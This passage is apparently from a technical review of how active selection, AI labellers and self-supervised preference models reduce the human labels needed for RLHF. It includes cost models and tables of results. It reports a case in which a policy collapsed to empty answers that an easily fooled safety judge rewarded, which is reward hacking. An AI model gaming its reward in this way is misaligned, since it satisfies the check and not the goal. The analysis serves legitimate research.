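*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports the most thorough negative result. The researchers trained four language models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with an online version of DPO in which the current policy writes the answers to be compared. Their active rule selected high-entropy prompts first, then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit scores. This rule had appeared to save Muldrew and colleagues a third of their labels on film reviews. The researchers compared it with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels and the same training.

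The labels came from AI judges ranging from DeBERTa, a small and easily fooled reward model, to GPT-5. The researchers measured how often each trained policy beat the model it started from, and tested it on seven standard benchmarks to see whether it had lost general ability.

They report 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, each with three runs per method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 and the active rule in 10, and many of the differences were within the variation between runs. With GPT-5 and its smaller versions as judges, random selection won all six:

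| Task | Judge | Policy | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Following instructions | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |

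Active selection did worse here than the paper's conclusion of little or no benefit suggests. In two of the last three rows, the actively trained policy did slightly worse than the model it started from. The 19-point gap for Qwen3-1.7B is far too large to be due to chance, since each method's runs varied by only about a point.

The researchers think random selection does well because a modern policy's own answers are already varied and relevant, so it can learn something from almost any pair. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. The selection rule they used may explain more of the result, since it also did worse than random selection in Lin and colleagues' tests on Llama-2. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one rule, on models with no more than 7 billion parameters. A rule that favoured variety might have done better.

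### The exception: training runs that collapse

Active selection did look better in one respect, which was that the model's benchmark accuracy changed less. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness with labels from Beaver, a reward model built for safety, random selection changed accuracy by an average of −9.55 points (standard deviation 15.90), while active selection changed it by +0.06 (0.36). With DeBERTa as the judge, the average change was −12.35 points (14.08) for random selection and −0.39 (0.84) for active selection.

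A standard deviation larger than the average usually means that one run went very wrong. The Beaver numbers, which come from three runs, fit one collapse of nearly 30 points and two runs that hardly changed. In one collapse that the researchers followed step by step, the average length of Gemma-2B's answers fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps and to zero after 500. Its win rate meanwhile rose above 70%, because Beaver scored an empty answer as safer than most real ones.

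Active selection does not reliably prevent collapse. Average benchmark accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. In one of those three (Llama-3.2-3B following instructions, with DeBERTa as judge), random selection did not cause a collapse. The difference between six and three is weak evidence that active selection helps, because each collapse may be due to one unlucky run. A better judge is a more dependable remedy, since none of the GPT-5 judges produced a collapse under either method.

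### Closer to real annotators

All of the judges in that test were machines. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares synthetic and human labels, although on simulated robots and mazes instead of language. It tests five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Each method started with eight labels and then chose 60 more comparisons to label from a pool of 150,000, either at random or by expected information gain.

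With synthetic labels, roughly 5% to 15% of which were wrong, three of the five methods learned significantly faster when comparisons were selected by information gain rather than at random. An ordinary ensemble gained the most. The researchers' own method gained little (p = 0.077), and dropout did slightly worse than with random selection. When the researchers used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, even the two best methods no longer benefited from active selection.

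Zhou and Biyik then repeated the experiment with labels that another project had collected from crowdworkers. None of the five methods beat its random version, and none predicted the labels well. They suspect that the crowdworkers had different preferences, while their method assumes one annotator with one set of preferences. That would fit the theory, in which uncertainty about a single set of scores poorly predicts disagreement among people. But crowdworkers also make more careless mistakes than a simulated labeller, which could explain the result too. Repeating the experiment with one careful person's labels for the same clips would distinguish between the two explanations.

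*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) examines how human and synthetic labels differ over the course of training, and shows how far a simulated labeller can be trusted to stand in for people. The team, at Apple, trained a simulated figure to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, an ensemble picked the pairs of clips on which its members disagreed most, and 50 people judged every pair. The team didn't run the whole procedure with randomly selected pairs, so the study can't show whether active selection helped.

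Human labels produced better policies than synthetic labels at first, but worse ones by the end. After one round, the policy for standing scored 0.66 with human labels and 0.54 with synthetic ones, where 1 matches a policy trained on the true reward. After the last round, the scores were 0.61 and 0.96. Walking and running followed the same pattern, although the early lead for human labels was larger for walking (0.87 against 0.69) and the late gaps were smaller for both. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the goal. Some of the late gap may instead arise because they scored every policy by the same formula that generated the synthetic labels, and people may have wanted something else. Either way, a simulation probably overstates what later human labels would achieve, so the last few of ten simulated rounds may make an active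 method look better than it would with human labels.

They also tried selecting pairs after people had labelled them. From the 200 pairs in the first round, they trained on the 100 with the highest agreement between annotators, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
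| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Random subsets gave clearly better results than the others on two tasks and did about as well as high-agreement subsets on the third. Training on the pairs that people disagreed about most gave the worst results on all three. This is evidence against acquisition functions that favor close comparisons, though it comes from a single round in which the policies had barely started to learn. It is also evidence against the common practice of discarding disputed labels, since high-agreement subsets did not clearly beat random ones on any task.

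Nobody seems to have published the experiment a developer would most like to see, in which a language model is trained twice on labels from paid annotators, once with actively chosen comparisons and once with random ones. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) tested actively chosen questions on live participants, with about 40 people per condition. Each participant answered questions for five minutes and then picked between news articles in 15 pairs, and the researchers measured how well they had predicted the picks. But the aim was to learn each reader's taste separately, which avoids the problem of pooling labels from people who disagree.

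*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) presents a method for choosing comparisons between language models as the answers come in, but still tests it by replaying datasets that others had already collected.

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) tested two rules for selecting prompts in a related problem, using comparisons to find out which of two models gives better answers. One rule picked the prompts with the most uncertain outcome, and the other picked the prompts on which the two answers differed most in wording. Both rules consistently did worse than picking prompts uniformly at random.

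### Why the studies disagree

These experiments differ in so many ways that the failures don't simply cancel the successes. The table sets them beside the main studies that reported savings:

| Study | Items compared | What the rule chose | What improved or didn't | Source of labels | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Fresh clips | Pairs | Policy | Synthetic | Mixed |
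| Gleave and Irving | Fixed answers | Prompt and pair together | Reward model | Many people | No gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Fixed answers | Prompt and pair together | Reward model | Many people | A third fewer labels |
| Asghari and colleagues | Fresh answers | Pairs | Policy | One simulated labeller | Gain of unstated size |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Fixed answers from 30 models | Pairs | Both | One AI judge | Depends on the rule |
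| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Fresh answers | Prompts, then pairs | Policy | One AI judge at a time | No consistent gain |
| Zhou and Biyik | Fixed clips | Pairs | Reward model | Synthetic | Gain for three of five methods |
| Zhou and Biyik | Fixed clips | Pairs | Reward model | Many people | No gain |

No single column in the table explains the results in the last one. The strength of the baseline, which the table omits, probably explains more than any of them. Random selection wasted labels on repeated prompts in Melo and colleagues' pool, and the tenfold saving at Google DeepMind is measured against offline training. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, random selection had fresh answers from the current policy and the same training as active learning, and active learning showed no advantage.

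Fresh answers can increase or reduce active learning's advantage over random selection. They give an active rule better pairs to choose from, so Gleave and Irving warn that a fixed pool may understate the benefit. But they also improve the random pairs. The advantage then depends on how much the candidates differ in usefulness, and sixteen answers from one well-trained policy may differ much less than answers from thirty models of very different quality.

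Choosing prompts, unlike choosing pairs, can leave some subjects underrepresented. A rule that always takes the highest-entropy prompts may keep selecting open-ended requests, which have many acceptable answers, and neglect the rest. Random selection covers every subject in proportion to its share of the prompts. Broad coverage matters most for a reward model, which has to score whatever the policy writes later. Melikidze and colleagues take random selection's strong results for reward models as a sign that variety matters more in reward-model training than wide gaps in quality.

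The table shows only one gain with labels from many people, Melo and colleagues' third result, and it required the variety bonus. Gains with a single simulated labeller are larger and more frequent. Disagreement between people weakening active learning would explain this difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

Researchers also count computing differently. *Random Is Hard to Beat* reports that one round of active selection and training on an H200 processor took 181 seconds, about 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random selection. Zhou and Biyik report 12.1 minutes for their own method against 9.9 for random selection, an increase of only 22%. The size of the increase depends largely on how much computing the random version already does. In DeepMind's simulation, for example, the version with random pairs also generated sixteen answers to every prompt,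 so the active version didn't need any extra answers.

### When active learning pays for itself

Whether any of this matters to a developer depends on the price of a label. Suppose random selection needs $N$ labels at a price of $p$ each, and active learning needs a share $s$ fewer. Each chosen label takes a share $h$ more of the annotators' time, because the comparisons are harder, and adds $c$ in computing. Building the system and waiting for it costs a fixed amount $F$. Active learning then saves money if

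$$sNp > (1-s)N(hp + c) + F$$

The left side is the price of the labels saved. The right side is the added cost of the labels still needed, plus the fixed cost.

When people give the labels, the extra computing adds little to the cost. At an assumed $4 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds in each round cost 19 cents. If a round covers a batch of 64 pairs, as the training settings suggest, that is 0.3 cents per label. Even if a round covered a single pair, 19 cents would be about 5% of $3.60, the lowest price for a usable pair in the earlier cost table. The 20-fold slowdown is a stronger objection when an AI judge supplies the labels. If an AI label cost a tenth of a cent, selecting it at 0.3 cents would cost three times as much as buying it.

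The fixed cost is harder to dismiss. Assume that engineering and delay come to $100,000, that chosen comparisons take no longer than random ones, and that computing is free. At the cheap price of $3.60 and the expert price of $27, active learning breaks even at these sizes:

| | $3.60 per pair | $27 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Labels it must save | 27,800 | 3,700 |
| Labels random selection would need, if active learning saves a third | 83,300 | 11,100 |
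| Labels random selection would need, if active learning saves a tenth | 278,000 | 37,000 |

A developer who needs 20,000 expert comparisons would therefore come out ahead if active learning saved a third of the annotation cost, but would lose money if it saved a tenth. With 20,000 cheap comparisons, no saving could cover the fixed cost, because the comparisons cost only $72,000 in total.

Christiano and colleagues calculated in 2017 that their 5,000 labels, which took about five hours, cost $36 at the American minimum wage, while computing for the same run cost $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. At $3.60 each, 5,000 labels would cost $18,000, so there is much more reason to save labels for today's language models than there was for Atari.

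If the comparisons that active learning selects are harder to label, the extra time can cancel the savings, whatever annotators are paid. For example, if active learning reduces the number of labels by a third but each remaining label takes 50% longer, total annotation time stays the same, and the developer still has to pay for computing and engineering.

Paying annotators while they wait also raises the cost of each label under active learning. Suppose each annotator judges one pair per round, taking the 1.92 minutes that lawyers needed in JudgmentBench, and then waits for the next. A round takes 124 seconds with random selection and 296 with active learning, so active learning would have to save 58% of the labels to keep total wages the same. This percentage doesn't depend on how much annotators are paid. A developer can avoid most of the waiting by giving annotators the next batch while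 the model is still updating, but the algorithm then chooses pairs using slightly outdated estimates.

All this depends on $s$, which a developer can't look up. Published values range from below zero to more than 80%, and nearly all are for simulated or replayed labels. To measure $s$ for a particular policy and group of annotators, the developer has to buy labels for a random sample as well as an actively selected one. With 5,000 pairs in each sample, this pilot would cost $36,000 at the cheap price and $270,000 at the expert price. Both samples can also be used for training, so the money isn't wasted.

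## Experiments that replace some or most human labels with AI labels

Having another AI model judge the comparisons can save far more human work than active learning does, and each judgment costs a fraction of a cent. Whether this makes the bias worse depends on which mistakes the AI makes and whether anyone checks its labels.

### How an AI labeller works

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe a typical procedure in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The prompt starts with instructions, which can be one sentence or as detailed as a human annotator's guidelines, followed by the text and two numbered summaries. After the AI labeller writes its reasons, the researchers add "Preferred Summary=" to the end of the prompt. They then take the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" coming next and scale them to add up to 1.

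The researchers have the AI model compare each pair of answers in both orders and average the results, because models often favour an answer for its position. If the model gives an answer a 0.9 probability of being better when it appears first and 0.5 when it appears second, the answer's label is 0.7. The reward model trains on this label and fits it best by scoring the answer log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the other. A human label would record only which answer won. However, the 0.7 measures the labelling model's uncertainty, not the share of people who would prefer the answer.

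Larger models are better labellers. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human labels on 78% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 63%. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of summary pairs, but Lee and colleagues tested the models only on pairs where the human annotator was confident, which probably raised the models' scores.

### AI labels against human labels

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles instead of human labels about harm. The model revised its own answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained it on the revisions. An AI labeller then chose the answer in each new pair that better fit the principles, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices together with human labels for helpfulness. One aim was to change the objective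 faster, by editing the list instead of collecting new human labels.

That project didn't directly compare the two kinds of label, so Lee and colleagues did. They had PaLM 2 relabel the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, all of which already had human labels. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and then trained a small policy on each reward model. New human evaluators judged the results:

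| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Answers judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators had no significant preference when they compared the two policies' summaries and helpful answers directly. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and adjusting for length cut their win rates against that model to 59% and 61%. Length therefore accounts for much of their improvement, but not for the lack of a significant preference between them.

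The tie is surprising because the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness). Part of the advantage of human labels may have come from learning the habits of the annotators who also labelled the test data, which wouldn't make responses better in the view of new evaluators.

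### The price and spread of AI labels

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They based the first figure on two GPT-4 passes per label at 2023 prices, and the second on the list price of Google's labelling service.

AI labels have since become much cheaper. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) paid between $0.31 and $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for five 2026 language models, with a median of $1.50. At the median price, labelling 100,000 pairs in both orders costs $300, compared with $360,000 for the cheapest usable human labels in the earlier cost table. Typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text, cost $0.02 to $0.20 per 1,000 judgments.

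These low prices help explain why AI labels have spread. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes AI judging as integral to training reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Tens of millions remained after they set aside every pair with an original human label, so people had labelled only a small part of this public data. However, a count of pairs doesn't show how many training recipes rely on AI labels, because AI-labelled datasets can be much larger than human-labelled ones.

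### Choosing which items people should label

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and AI labels together, and it did no better than one trained on human labels alone. But they used both labels for every pair, whereas routing sends each pair to either a person or an AI labeller, depending on where human effort should help most.

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for deciding which pairs of answers humans should label and which an AI should label. The team used labels from both crowdworkers and GPT-4 for the pairs in the MultiPref dataset. They made many mixes of the human and AI labels, trained a reward model on each mix, and recorded its score on RewardBench. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict that score from the number of human-labelled pairs with certain features, such as a long prompt or two similar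 answers. This let them choose the new mix with the highest predicted score without training a reward model on each candidate.

The chosen mix used human labels for about 37% of MultiPref and scored higher than using human labels throughout. Results were similar on HelpSteer2 and AlpacaFarm. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderately complex requests. Miranda suggests that simple items don't need human labels, while the most complex ones may be just as hard for people as for AI.

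This experiment reused existing human labels, and its result is only weak evidence of good routing. If GPT-4's labels suited RewardBench better than the crowdworkers' did, almost any mix containing them might have beaten the human labels alone. The regression must also be trained on a dataset with both human and AI labels, so a developer saves nothing until the next dataset.

### Finding the AI's mistakes

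*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs that the AI has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. The reward model mostly learns the patterns that many labels share, so an isolated mistake stands out. If it scores GPT-4o's chosen answer 3 points above the other, the label fits the pattern, but if the gap is around zero or negative, the label may be wrong.

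People relabel pairs with low gaps, except for the most negative ones, whose labels the method reverses automatically. The next reward model trains on four copies of each human label and on the AI labels with wide gaps. After several rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset.

For Anthropic's dialogues, people supplied 6% of the labels, or about 9,700 of 161,000. For Reddit summaries they supplied 7%, or about 6,500 of 93,000. Xu and colleagues trained policies with DPO and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare their answers with the starting model's:

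| Training labels | Win rate, dialogues | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, altered by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human, as annotators gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

The "human" labels in the first four rows come from public datasets, but Xu and colleagues altered them. They trained a reward model on all the labels, then reversed every label that the model disagreed with, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They regard most of the reversed labels as annotators' mistakes, and the better win rates after the change support this view. But the altered labels all match a reward model's predictions, so another reward model can learn them much more easily than real people's choices. The experiment therefore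 doesn't show that 6% of fresh human labels would be enough.

It is also unclear how much the choice of pairs contributed. One test on the dialogues started from the weaker GPT-4o mini and added five rounds of human labels on chosen pairs. This raised the reward model's accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% when the researchers neither repeated the human labels to give them more weight nor dropped doubtful AI labels. With both steps, accuracy reached 87.7%. The random baseline used neither step, so much of RLTHF's lead may come from how it weights and cleans the labels. A fairer baseline would apply both steps to randomly chosen pairs.

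### Extending human labels to 26 million pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected new human labels for Skywork-Reward-V2. Over eight rounds, people checked a small share of about a million pairs, and AI labelled the rest. The prompt for each AI label included similar pairs that people had already judged.

After each round, the team tested a reward model on the human-labelled pairs. For each pair the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the AI to label, and for each pair it got right with 90% confidence, they retrieved one.

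The second stage used no new human labels. The team kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with a reward model trained solely on human-checked data, and with either the AI labellers or the best reward model from the first stage. In total they kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

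The human part mattered more than its size suggests. In a test of a single round, having AI labellers filter the data raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Another test varied what the annotators had to work with:

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on what to look for | 1.1 |
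| Full instructions, search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

The data subsets alone could cause differences of up to 0.6 points, so the first gain may not be real. Annotators helped a great deal when they had good tools, but little, if at all, when they just read two answers and picked one. A developer who saves money by using fewer human labels would probably benefit from spending some of the savings on better ones.

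There's also evidence that this approach reduced bias. On benchmark pairs where style favours the wrong answer, the new model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the 70-billion-parameter model. But the team couldn't repeat the whole project without people, so nobody knows how much of the improvement depended on human involvement.

### Biases of AI labellers

Position bias was the best-known problem with AI labellers, but the newest models show little of it. Lukassen and colleagues measured it by swapping the order of the answers and subtracting the changes that occurred when they repeated the question without swapping. Swapping changed 37% of verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, both older models, but no more than 6% for any of the five 2026 models.

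Other models still have position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four models on 1,200 pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders and not allowing ties. The models chose the same position both times for 24% to 53% of the pairs. Averaging the results from the two orders keeps the labels from favouring one position, but when a model picks the first summary both times, the average contains little information about which summary is better.

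Length bias has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five 2026 models tended to switch away from a better answer when Lukassen and colleagues padded it. Emotional tone affected the newer models at least as much as the older ones, and it affected decision models just as much. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone cut a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. GPT-4 Turbo, which rewrote the answers, may also have made them less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

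Researchers can tell whether AI labels are more biased than human ones only if people and models judge the same items. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared the two on spoken conversations, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) on answers in several languages. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the preference for Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, on 30 pairs.

| Study | Preference for | People | AI labellers |
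|---|---|---|---|
| *MTalk-Bench* | Longer answers | +12.9% | +17.3% |
| *MTalk-Bench* | The first answer | −1.8% | +4.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *PRIMEAPE* | Longer answers | Baseline | From 2.0 points below people to 11.3 above |
| *Judging the Judges* | Markdown | 57% | 74% to 97% for four of five models |

AI labellers mostly share people's biases, but to a stronger degree. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a pair a tie and the AI picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The finding that AI labellers prefer Markdown more than people do is less certain, because only two people took part. One of the five models, GPT-4o, preferred Markdown about as much as they did.

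AI labellers also tend to favour their own writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which models preferred their own answers, answers from related models, and text they found predictable. Because a model's own answers may be better, some researchers test for this bias on tasks with checkable answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake, and sometimes overrated models from the same company.

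In ordinary RLHF, both answers come from one policy, so an AI labeller's bias towards one company's models makes little difference. A bias towards familiar text still matters, because training would move the policy towards the labeller's own style. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) uses different models to write and judge answers, with three judges for each answer. This prevents a model from judging its own answers, but the models may still share biases.

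### Mistakes that routing misses

Routing by uncertainty sends a case to a person when an AI labeller has low confidence, several labellers disagree, or a reward model flags a label as unusual. It can't catch a mistake that every AI makes with high confidence.

RLTHF shows how this could happen. Suppose GPT-4o mislabels 25 of 100 pairs, 15 through unrelated slips and 10 because it favours the longer answer. The reward model learns to favour length too, so it scores the longer answer far above the shorter one in those 10 pairs. People correct the 15 slips, but the 10 biased labels go back into training as trusted data. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the trusted labels, but this covers fewer than 0.1% of the pairs and is only meant to confirm that the AI has roughly understood the task.

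Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many mistakes AI models share. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority of 100 people set the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula used earlier for annotators, their nine votes were worth

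$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. The equivalent figures for people on this and two similar datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8. On a set of preference comparisons, the nine models were again worth about two votes.

These results allow a rough test of routing. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them. Their majority vote was wrong on 280 items overall. If a developer sent every item with any disagreement to human annotators, the annotators would see 251 of the 280 errors, or 90%, but would have to label 68% of the items. To save more human work, the developer would have to accept the majority label on some items where the models disagreed, and more errors would go unreviewed.

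Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested routing cases from a cheap decision model to larger language models. The decision model's confidence predicted its errors fairly well in most tests. But when it was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Routing uncertain cases to the language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single model, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight and fast, low-priced models as the second stage.

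Many of these confident "errors" were on items that the human raters disagreed on, so some may have been reasonable minority opinions. The second stage was always another AI. A person might well have been right where all the models were wrong, but the item would first have had to be sent to a person.

Whether routing would catch a biased verdict depends on the bias. Lukassen and colleagues found that most misleading cues changed a decision model's verdict mainly when its confidence had been low. Across those tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. Routing would catch many of these cases. But an emotional tone or an invented citation in the better answer changed even confident verdicts, and routing would miss many of those.

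The obvious remedy is to have people also check a random sample of the labels the AI was confident about. If 9% are wrong, a sample of 500 would contain about 45 errors and give the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The check would cost $1,800 at $3.60 per pair, or $13,500 at the expert price of $27. People can catch only the errors they don't make themselves, so they may well miss a preference for longer responses.

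### When to use AI labels

AI labels are cheap and consistent. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026, which repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on general questions. This consistency keeps random error low but doesn't reduce bias.

Written principles are a better argument for AI labels. A company can publish its principles, let outsiders criticise them, and relabel everything for a few hundred dollars when it changes them. Principles could also protect a minority that human voting would hurt. In the earlier example of the college admissions chatbot, most users would vote against mentioning the Pell Grant, but the company could write a principle that the AI labeller should favour answers that mention it.

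AI labellers don't always follow instructions. Lukassen and colleagues told every model to ignore the order of the answers, but the order still changed up to 24% of the decision models' verdicts.

A principle also protects only the minorities its writers thought of. With human labels, a developer can record who disagreed and look for groups among them. An AI labeller gives only one model's opinion, and Kohli cites work showing that such models are poorly calibrated on items where people disagree. RLTHF reversed a quarter of the human dialogue labels, which probably removed some genuine differences in taste along with the mistakes.

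The final policy is harder to evaluate when the judge is also an AI. Xu and colleagues sensibly used Claude as the judge because GPT models had supplied the labels, but models from different companies share many mistakes. Kohli also cites a proof that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's bias can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

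AI labels are a reasonable choice for most training comparisons, as long as people label the test set and a random part of the training set. Lee and colleagues advise against relying on AI labels in medicine, law and employment, and would treat carefully trained human experts as the standard there. At $27 a pair, 2,000 expert comparisons for a test set would cost $54,000, a small part of what a developer saves by using AI labels for 100,000 training pairs.

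## Preference models trained with few or no preference labels

The AI labels in the previous section came from a separate judge, usually a chatbot already trained on human feedback. Self-supervised preference modelling tries to do without new comparison labels. Its training signal may be votes that people have already cast on internet forums, differences between language models, or the judgments of the model being trained. All of these cost far less per comparison than paid annotators, but they have their own biases.

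### Votes from internet forums

Visitors to question-and-answer sites vote on answers without pay. In 2021 Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed preference-model pretraining, which trains a preference model on these votes before training it on a small set of human comparison labels. According to *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), this helped the model learn more from small sets of labels, but the experiments used only about 5,000 labels and tested the model on the same kind of data.

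WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a much larger version. For each training pair, the team sampled two replies to the same StackExchange question and treated the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the chosen answer. They collected about 15 million pairs and trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on them with the Bradley–Terry loss. In a smaller test, training on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave almost the same RewardBench score as training on votes from the whole site (83.3 against 84.4), so the model was learning something fairly general.

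The effect of adding more votes depended on the type of test. On answers designed to mislead, such as fluent but irrelevant ones, every model improved steadily. On questions with checkable answers, the largest model improved on every test, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest didn't improve on any. On subjective judgments, more votes didn't help models of any size.

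Wang and colleagues suspect that style explains why more votes didn't help WorldPM predict the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4. Both tend to reward long, heavily formatted answers, while WorldPM relied less on style as it trained on more votes. Style can't be the whole explanation, because it hardly affected HelpSteer2's trained annotators, and more votes didn't improve predictions of their choices either. Disagreement between annotators also limits how well any model can predict their choices, and votes on a programming forum may be little help in predicting who will like which poem.

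The votes were more useful as preparation for ordinary labels. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter reward model without and with WorldPM training, after adjustment for style:

| Labels used afterwards | Choices of Chatbot Arena users | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (HelpSteer2) | 64.8% → 66.7% | 69.9% → 77.2% |
| 100,000 (UltraFeedback) | 65.1% → 66.9% | 72.8% → 78.2% |
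| 800,000 (RLHFlow) | 68.1% → 68.9% | 79.4% → 83.0% |

A preference model trained on 7,000 labels starting from WorldPM did better than one trained on 100,000 labels without it. But the two datasets differ in quality as well as size, and the labels in the larger one, UltraFeedback, came from an AI. The paper also reports its gains as relative percentages, which makes them look larger. For example, it reports a rise from 70.5% to 78.8% on a coding test as a gain of 11.72%.

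### Recognising which model wrote an answer

POLAR uses no judgments of quality at all in its main training stage. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the idea that a reward model measures how far a policy is from the one the developer wants. They therefore train a model to recognise whether two texts came from the same policy:

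1. Take the opening of an ordinary text and pick two language models at random from a pool of 184.
2. Have one model continue the text twice, giving $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the other continue it once, giving $B$.
3. Train the reward model to give the pair from the same model a higher score, by minimising $-\log \sigma\left(r(A_1, A_2) - r(A_1, B)\right)$.
4. Fine-tune it on 150,000 prompts with three answers each, ranked by people. The best answer serves as a reference, and the model learns that the second-best is closer to it than the worst.
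5. During reinforcement learning, reward the policy for answers that resemble a reference answer to the same prompt.

The fourth step is necessary. It raised the 1.8-billion-parameter version's accuracy in predicting human preferences from 66.3% to 74.0%. Without it, the model was about as accurate as a simple measure of how similar two texts are (65.5%).

Policies trained with POLAR did well. Llama 3.1 8B's average over 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3, compared with 49.6 for the best conventional reward model. But POLAR also had a reference answer from a strong model such as GPT-4o for each of 1.25 million prompts. Dou and colleagues separated these advantages in an experiment with another policy, InternLM3-8B:

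| Reward model used in training | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 56.5 |
| Conventional, trained on the same human rankings | 59.7 |
| With reference answers added | 60.8 |
| With reference answers and POLAR's first stage | 63.2 |

Recognising policies therefore contributed 2.4 of the 6.7 points. Nearly half of the improvement could be obtained with a conventional reward model and the 150,000 rankings.

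The savings in labels are also smaller than they look. A comparison in the paper's appendix lists a rival, Skywork-Reward-8B, as using about 40 million labelled examples, but the same appendix elsewhere gives its training set as 80,000 pairs, fewer than POLAR needed. The first stage of training the larger POLAR model took 912 processors 175 hours, which would cost about $640,000 at the $4 per processor-hour assumed earlier, excluding the cost of generating the texts.

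Rewarding resemblance has a drawback, because a policy trained on the scores would learn to copy the reference's style as well as its accuracy. When the prompt asked how many r's are in "strawberry", POLAR gave −1.3 to a correct answer worded much like the reference and −6.5 to a correct answer that counted the letters first. Wrong answers scored lower still, so the ranking was sensible.

### Larger models against smaller ones

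Delta learning needs neither a judge nor a reward model. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small language models answer the same prompts and assumed that the larger model's answer was always better. They then trained a policy on these pairs with DPO.

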